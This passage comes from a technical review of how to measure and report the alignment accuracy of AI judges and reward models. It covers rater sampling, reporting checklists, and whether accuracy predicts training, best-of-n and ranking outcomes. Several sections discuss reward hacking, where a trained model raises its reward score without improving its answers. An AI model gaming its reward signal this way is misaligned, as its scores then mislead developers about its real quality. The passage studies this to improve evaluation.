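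One of the exceptions Dorner and Hardt list matters for preferences. The theorem can fail if label noise favours the worse classifier. Suppose raters split 95 to 5 on half the pairs and 55 to 45 on the rest. Evaluator A picks the majority's preferred output on 95% of the clear pairs and 60% of the close ones, and evaluator B does so on 90% and 75%. B agrees with the majority more often overall, 82.5% to 77.5%. But A matches single votes more often, 70.8% to 69.3%, because nearly half the raters share its mistakes on close pairs, so those mistakes barely lower its agreement. Collecting one label each on more pairs would only make A's lead more certain. A developer who wants to measure agreement with the majority therefore needs several labels for each close pair, though one per pair is enough to measure agreement with a random user.

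A second exception is when preparing a pair costs much more than labelling it, as it may when the outputs are long research reports. Extra labels per pair then become a better use of the budget. With the variances in the table, the best number of labels per pair is about two if preparing a new pair costs as much as one label, and about four if it costs as much as four labels.

Other researchers recommend far more raters per item, mainly because they measure something else. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated comparisons between two models using five sets of human ratings. They found that about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough for a reliable comparison on at least one metric, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item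 could be worthwhile. Korn and Welty, who both worked on *Forest vs Tree*, explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that adding items generally helps more when measuring accuracy against a majority vote, while adding raters helps more when measuring how well a model captures the range of opinion. The simulated models in *Forest vs Tree* also gave as many responses to each item as the people did, so some of the benefit of extra responses came from averaging out randomness in the models. A reward model that always gives the same score would not gain from that.

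Estimating human-human agreement, and therefore the ceiling, still requires multiple labels per pair. A practical compromise is to collect one label on most pairs and two or more on a random subset. If human-human agreement is around 70%, a subset of 300 pairs with two labels each would estimate it to within about five percentage points.

The number of different raters deserves as much attention as either choice. With 20 raters and a within-rater correlation of 0.05, the margin of error on an accuracy of 75% can't fall below 4.2 points, even with unlimited pairs. Spreading 1,000 labels over 200 raters instead of 20 reduces the margin from 5.0 points to 2.9, though recruiting and training more people may cost more.

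Researchers can also collect more labels where they are most useful. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having a judge rate every item and people rate a sample, with more human ratings for the kinds of item on which the judge predicts those ratings poorly. The same idea applies to measuring alignment accuracy. A type of pair on which the evaluator is 60% accurate needs about 2.2 times as many labels as an equally common type on which it is 95% accurate. Researchers then have to reweight the overall score, or it will be too low.

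### What to report

A reader needs the following information to interpret an alignment accuracy score:

- **The sample:** how many labels, pairs, prompts and raters the score rests on, and the largest share of labels from any one rater. Miller recommends printing the number of clusters beside the number of questions.
- **The raters:** who they were, how the researchers screened them, what instructions they followed, and whether any of them also labelled the evaluator's training data.
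- **The pairs:** which systems wrote the outputs, which pairs the researchers removed and why, and accuracy at each strength of preference.
- **The label:** whether it is one person's vote or a majority, and of how many.
- **Ties, order and missing verdicts:** the counting rule for each, and how often the evaluator failed to choose. GLM-5.1 gave no usable verdict on about 70% of the psychotherapy pairs in Krishnan and colleagues' study, so their results for that dataset describe only the remainder.
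- **Uncertainty:** a 95% interval, and whether it allows for new prompts, new raters or both.
- **A human comparison on the same pairs:** human-human agreement, or preferably a held-out person's score against the same kind of label. He and colleagues recommend giving this separately for items with high and low consensus.
- **Comparisons between evaluators:** how many pairs each one alone got right, and how many other judges or prompts the researchers tried.
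- **Weighting:** the target mix, where its shares came from, and the effective sample size.

Much of this becomes unnecessary if researchers publish one row per vote, listing the vote, the evaluator's verdict, the order of the outputs, the rater's group, and anonymous codes for the prompt and rater. Readers can then count ties differently, resample by rater or reweight the results to match their own users, which they can't do with only a percentage.

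## Whether a higher score leads to better results

Developers use evaluators to train language models, to pick the best of several outputs and to rank competing systems. Different mistakes matter for each use, so two evaluators with the same alignment accuracy can perform equally well in one use and differ greatly in another.

### Early evidence from trained models

Lee and colleagues tested whether more accurate labels produce a better model. They had one judge label pairs of summaries with two prompts, which gave alignment accuracies of 76.1% and 78.0%. They then trained a reward model and a summarizer on each set of labels. People preferred the summarizer trained on the more accurate labels 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for summary length.

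That is a large improvement for 1.9 points of accuracy, and Lee and colleagues caution that two models are too few for a firm conclusion. Other results in their paper complicate the finding. The reward model trained on the more accurate labels was less accurate on held-out human preferences (74.2% against 77.9%), so the better summarizer had learned from the less accurate reward model.

They also trained a summarizer on labels from their smallest judge, which was 62.7% accurate. People preferred it to a baseline without preference training 68% of the time, compared with 71% for a summarizer trained on labels that were 78.0% accurate. The difference was not statistically significant. Against the same baseline, the two summarizers in the first test won 63% and 67% of the time. A 15-point gap in label accuracy therefore made no more difference to win rates than the first test's gap of about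 two points.

Frick and colleagues ran a larger test in 2024 with nine reward models. For each of 8,000 prompts, each reward model scored 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B. They paired the highest-scoring answer with one chosen at random from the ranking, and trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely without using a reward model during training. They then entered the nine trained models in Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes.

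Of the metrics the researchers calculated on human votes, accuracy best predicted how well the trained models did, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that a language model can exploit any weak area during training. Accuracy on RewardBench was negatively correlated with the trained models' performance.

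This is the best evidence that alignment accuracy predicts the outcome of training, because real users judged the final models. But it covers only nine reward models, so the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.77 is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and OffsetBias also had almost equally low accuracy on human votes, but the model trained with OffsetBias came fourth of the nine, with an Arena score of 1200, and the one trained with Nemotron came last, with 1172. The original Llama scored 1178, so training on Nemotron's preferences brought no measurable improvement.

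### Similar accuracy, different outcomes

Human votes on trained models are expensive, which limits how many reward models a study can compare. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided this cost by using reward models in place of people. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each one in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect evaluators, which gave 90 pairings.

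For each pairing, they measured the evaluator's accuracy against the standard. They also optimized Llama 3 8B for the evaluator's scores, then divided its improvement on the standard's scores by the improvement from optimizing for the standard directly. They used two optimization methods. In best-of-n, the reward model picks the highest-scoring of many outputs (here 1,280), and the language model itself doesn't change. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, changes the language model.

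The rank correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Squaring the ordinary correlations (0.752 and 0.640) suggests that accuracy accounted for about 57% of the variation in outcomes with best-of-n and 41% with PPO. Wen and colleagues describe the remaining variation, among evaluators of similar accuracy, as considerable. The most accurate evaluator often failed to produce the best model. With PPO, its average reciprocal rank was 0.52, about the same as coming second of nine every time.

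The 90 pairings came from only ten reward models, so they are not independent tests. Flipped labels also produce unusually simple errors. Reward models in use differ in training data, size and the biases they learned from raters, and accuracy may predict results less well when errors are more systematic.

*R-Align* (2026) compares two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored about the same on three benchmarks, including Frick and colleagues' set of human votes. The researchers used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, and the scores each judge gave rose steadily. In tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the results of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The second model had learned to raise its score without improving its answers, which researchers call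 reward hacking.

### How training finds a reward model's mistakes

Random errors alone would not cause a collapse. Wen and colleagues worked out what to expect if each score were the output's true quality plus unrelated noise, with both normally distributed. If $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of quality and $\sigma$ that of the noise, then the share of any increase in score that reflects real improvement is

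$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$$

They calculated the relationship between $d$ and accuracy numerically, but it also has a simple exact form. With $A$ for accuracy measured against true quality,

$$d = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(A - \tfrac12)\big)$$

| Accuracy | Share of the increase in score that is real |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

In the experiments, outputs sometimes got worse as their scores rose. This would never happen if all errors were of the kind just described. Accuracy would then be an excellent guide, although a reward model with 75% accuracy would still waste half the effort. With one reward model as the standard, true quality hardly dropped as best-of-n selection became more intense. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly every evaluator, including some that were about as accurate as those tested against the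 first standard.

The likely reason is that optimization changes which outputs appear. Researchers measure accuracy on a fixed set of output pairs, usually generated before training. If one output in a thousand has a feature that the reward model overrates, such as a confident but empty conclusion, those errors hardly affect the measured accuracy. Training then makes such outputs more common because they score highly, until the reward model is mostly scoring outputs of a kind that the test set barely included.

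Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of each mistake, which affects reinforcement learning. Training pushes a model much more strongly toward a bad answer if the reward model scores it far above every other answer than if it scores it slightly above a good one.

Several results fit this explanation. Accuracy predicted outcomes better for best-of-n, which can only choose among the original model's outputs, than for PPO, which can move well away from them. Using DPO may have made accuracy look like a better predictor in Frick and colleagues' study for the same reason, because the reward models only had to rank answers from the original Llama. When Wen and colleagues repeated their PPO experiment with different penalties for moving away from the original model, the rank correlation was 0.48 with no penalty and 0.67 with a moderate one. Their main experiment also used no penalty but found 0.61,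 so part of that difference may be noise.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Score differences can also be too small. In reinforcement learning, an output becomes more likely if its score is above the average for that prompt and less likely if it is below, and the size of the change depends on the distance from the average. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the language model writes, the language model barely changes, even if the reward model ranks every output correctly.

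In an invented example, a language model writes four outputs equally often. Output 1 is the best and output 4 the worst.

| Reward model | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Accuracy over the six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 100% |
| Y | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 83% |

Both reward models give an average score of 0.50. Output 1, the best output, scores 0.02 above the average with X and 0.40 above it with Y, so the initial push towards it is 20 times stronger with Y, the less accurate reward model.

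Multiplying all of X's scores by 20 would solve the problem here, and developers routinely put reward models on a common scale. But this rescaling doesn't help a reward model that uses most of its range to separate sensible answers from gibberish. If the language model never writes gibberish, its outputs will still have nearly identical scores.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that this effect can outweigh any advantage in accuracy. They measure the variance of a reward model's scores over the outputs that the language model is likely to write. Their lower bound on the time needed to reach a given improvement is inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance, so dividing the variance by 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. They also proved, for a simplified language model, that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily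 long to produce an improvement that an almost completely inaccurate one produces quickly, because the inaccurate one scores a single good output far above all the rest.

They then tested the idea on Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, using a separate reward model in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own outputs and outputs from a public dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the scores of the reward model that replaced human preferences, so the sixth still ranked outputs perfectly but gave them similar scores.

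| Share of training prompts with the model's own outputs | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the model's own outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed standard | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed standard improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the language model's own outputs and −0.51 for accuracy on the dataset's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

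Those negative correlations don't mean that accuracy does harm. They come from six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. Variance and accuracy on the model's own outputs rank the other five identically, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The table's last column shows that a developer who tested those five on the public dataset would have ranked them in nearly the reverse order and chosen the one with the lowest accuracy on the outputs it was about to score.

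Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on outputs of the model being optimized. This is probably compatible with Razin and colleagues' finding. Flipped labels make a reward model worse at judging all kinds of output, so any reasonable set of pairs will show the decline. Razin and colleagues' reward models were trained on different kinds of output, and each was better at judging the kind it was trained on.

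The best reward model can also depend on the language model. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models with four public reward models, and no single reward model was best for all of them. High reward variance was not enough on its own either. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model, and the scores it gave rose the most during training, but it was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise to match. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because a less accurate reward model that gives a fast start can lead to reward hacking later.

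A follow-up paper, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), proved that some errors are harmless and some even help. An error has little effect if it is on an output that the language model almost never writes. An error also usually has little effect if it leaves a poor output with a below-average score. An error can help if it scores a mediocre output too low and the language model writes that output often. With correct scores, the language model may settle on that output because it beats the average, and take a very long time to find a better but rarer one.

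Shang and colleagues used these results to design versions of accuracy that account for how much harm each error would do. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these versions usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

For training, the most useful additions to an accuracy score are therefore the variation in scores and the accuracy on outputs from the model to be trained. Measuring both requires only a sample of several outputs per prompt, with human labels for the accuracy. Using more outputs per prompt also makes accuracy slightly more predictive. In Wen and colleagues' PPO experiments, its rank correlation with the outcome was 0.67 with five responses per prompt and 0.64 with two. The choice of prompts also affects how well accuracy predicts results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which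 tests reward models on personal preferences, reports a significantly higher correlation with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks.

Calibration looks less useful for predicting results. An evaluator is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, for example if it is correct on 70% of the pairs where it is 70% confident. In the same experiments, calibration error had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with best-of-n outcomes and 0.06 with PPO outcomes.

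### Picking the best of several outputs

Best-of-n can also be used on its own, as when a chatbot writes 16 answers to a question and shows the user only the one with the highest score. The variance of the scores makes no difference, because the user sees the same answer whether its score is highest by 0.01 or by 10. Razin and colleagues point out that no reward model can do better for this use than one that ranks every pair correctly.

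Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, studied what happens when the rankings are imperfect. They measure a reward model's error, $\varepsilon$, as the rate at which it disagrees with true quality about two outputs from the same language model, with half an error when only one of them calls a tie. Without ties, this is one minus the accuracy on such pairs. They measure success by win rate, the probability that the chosen output is better than an ordinary output from the same model. Compared with an ideal way of producing outputs, best-of-n falls short by at most a constant multiple of

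$$N\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon) + \text{the cost of searching too few outputs}$$

The second part shrinks as the number of outputs, $N$, increases, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an excellent answer. The first part grows with $N$ because best-of-n can make any particular output up to $N$ times as common, including the outputs the reward model misjudges most.

A reward model can have very high accuracy and still give its highest scores to useless answers. Suppose a language model gives a useless answer 1% of the time, and the reward model scores useless answers above all others but ranks everything else perfectly. The reward model is wrong only on pairs with exactly one useless answer, which make up about 2% of all pairs, so its accuracy is about 98%.

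| Number of answers | Chance that the chosen answer is useless | Win rate | Win rate with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 4% | 77% | 80% |
| 16 | 15% | 80% | 94% |
| 64 | 47% | 52% | 98% |
| 256 | 92% | 8% | 99.6% |

The win rate peaks at about 82%, when the reward model chooses from around ten answers, and then falls sharply as the number of answers grows. Another reward model with 98% accuracy might make mistakes only when comparing answers of almost equal quality. Its win rate would stay close to the last column, however many answers it chose from.

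Sriraman and Block proved that best-of-$N$ with a well-chosen $N$ is close to the best possible method. Any other method of choosing from a sample using the same scores will, in some cases, do no better than their bound, apart from a logarithmic factor. This supports using pairwise accuracy for this purpose, but only on pairs from the language model that will write the answers. The guarantee also covers only win rate, not average quality. A disastrous answer counts as one loss, the same as a slightly disappointing one, so a low pairwise error doesn't rule out rare disasters.

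Their theory suggests that choosing at random from a fixed top share of the answers, instead of taking the highest-scoring one, would limit the damage from a large $N$. In the invented case, choosing from the top tenth of a very large sample would give a useless answer 10% of the time and a win rate of 86%. Adding more answers would no longer make the results worse.

The problem also occurs in practice. Frick and colleagues had reward models pick from up to 32 answers to questions with known solutions. On the coding questions, many of the reward models began to pick worse answers as the number of candidates grew.

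A natural addition is to measure accuracy separately by how far apart the two answers are in quality. The flawed reward model above would score zero on pairs of one useless and one good answer, while the harmless one would lose points only on close pairs. But pairs with a useless answer and a good one may be rare, and a random sample of 500 would contain about ten. A more direct check is to have people compare the chosen answer with an ordinary one at several values of $N$, and to stop increasing $N$ when the chosen answer's win rate stops rising.

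### Ranking systems

When developers use a judge to decide which of several chatbots is best, the number of mistakes it makes matters less than whether those mistakes favour one chatbot. Suppose people prefer chatbot A to chatbot B on 600 of 1,000 pairs of responses. Judge 1 has an accuracy of 70%, and it is wrong on 30% of the pairs A won and 30% of the pairs B won. It gives A 540 wins, which understates A's lead but ranks the two correctly. Judge 2 has an accuracy of 85%, but all 150 of its mistakes favour B, so it gives A only 450 wins and wrongly ranks B first.

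Real examples come from Frick and colleagues, who compared each evaluator's ranking of 20 chatbots with the ranking from human votes. The first five rows of the table show prompted judges, with the name of the prompt in brackets, and the last row shows a reward model.

| Evaluator | Accuracy | Rank correlation over 20 chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Combined judges (ArenaHard) | 68.6% | 0.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 (ArenaHard) | 65.7% | 0.97 |
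| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (AlpacaEval) | 65.3% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (AlpacaEval) | 65.3% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro 001 (ArenaHard) | 62.6% | 0.94 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9% | 0.81 |

The older Gemini judge was almost three points less accurate than Claude or Llama with the AlpacaEval prompt, but its ranking of the chatbots was closer to people's. However, how closely an evaluator's ranking matched people's had almost no relationship with the performance of the models that Frick and colleagues trained with it.

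*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that the quality gap between the two texts being compared explains much of the difference between accuracy and ranking ability. Researchers usually build a ranking by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to many verdicts. A verdict for the worse text has little effect on the fit when the better text has a 55% chance of winning, but it is strong evidence for the wrong order when that chance is 95%. Alignment accuracy counts both mistakes equally.

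A simulation tested the argument with judges that all agreed with simulated human votes exactly 60% of the time. The judges differed only in which pairs they got wrong. As more of their disagreements fell on pairs with large gaps, their rankings moved sharply away from the true order, even though they became more accurate on close pairs.

The effect depends on the agreement rate being as low as 60%. In further simulations, the differences between judges shrank as agreement rose, because all the rankings approached the true one. The differences were also smaller when judges guessed on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing with people. The simulation proves that equally accurate judges can produce rankings of unequal quality, but it probably exaggerates the difference for a judge with an accuracy of 80%.

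Brocai and Becker also tested six small judges on 200 school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and on 200 student essays that people had graded from 1 to 6. These tests measured how consistent each judge was when the order of the texts changed, not how often it agreed with people on individual pairs, so they support the argument about the quality gap only indirectly.

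A judge's consistency on the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps had a correlation of 0.90 with how well it recovered the human ranking. The correlation was 0.56 for consistency on all pairs and 0.25 for consistency on the closest pairs. On the reading passages, Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders only 22% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano, but their rankings were about equally close to the teachers', with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69.

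These correlations are based on 12 data points, from six judges tested twice. Only the correlation for large gaps was statistically significant, and Brocai and Becker conclude that overall consistency is too noisy for choosing a judge. But the data don't establish that it is uninformative, because with so few points, a measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.86. Both collections also come from education, where the texts differ widely in quality.

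Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and when the systems being compared are nearly equal. Developers often compare nearly equal systems to find out whether a new version of a chatbot is slightly better than the last one. A judge that reliably separates strong chatbots from weak ones may not help with that decision, even if it has a high rank correlation over 20 varied chatbots.

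For a broad ranking, the most direct measurement is the correlation between the judge's ranking and a human ranking of the same systems. Accuracy by quality gap can help explain a low correlation. For two similar systems, a more useful test is to compare the judge's accuracy on the pairs where people preferred each system. That comparison would have shown that Judge 2 favored B, since it was right on 75% of the pairs that A won and all of those that B won.

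Calibration matters when the size of a model's lead is important as well as the ranking. If 60% of raters prefer model A's answer on every pair, a judge that always picks A gives it a 100% win rate. A judge that gives A's answer a probability of 0.6 on every pair has the same accuracy, but its average probability equals the correct win rate of 60%.
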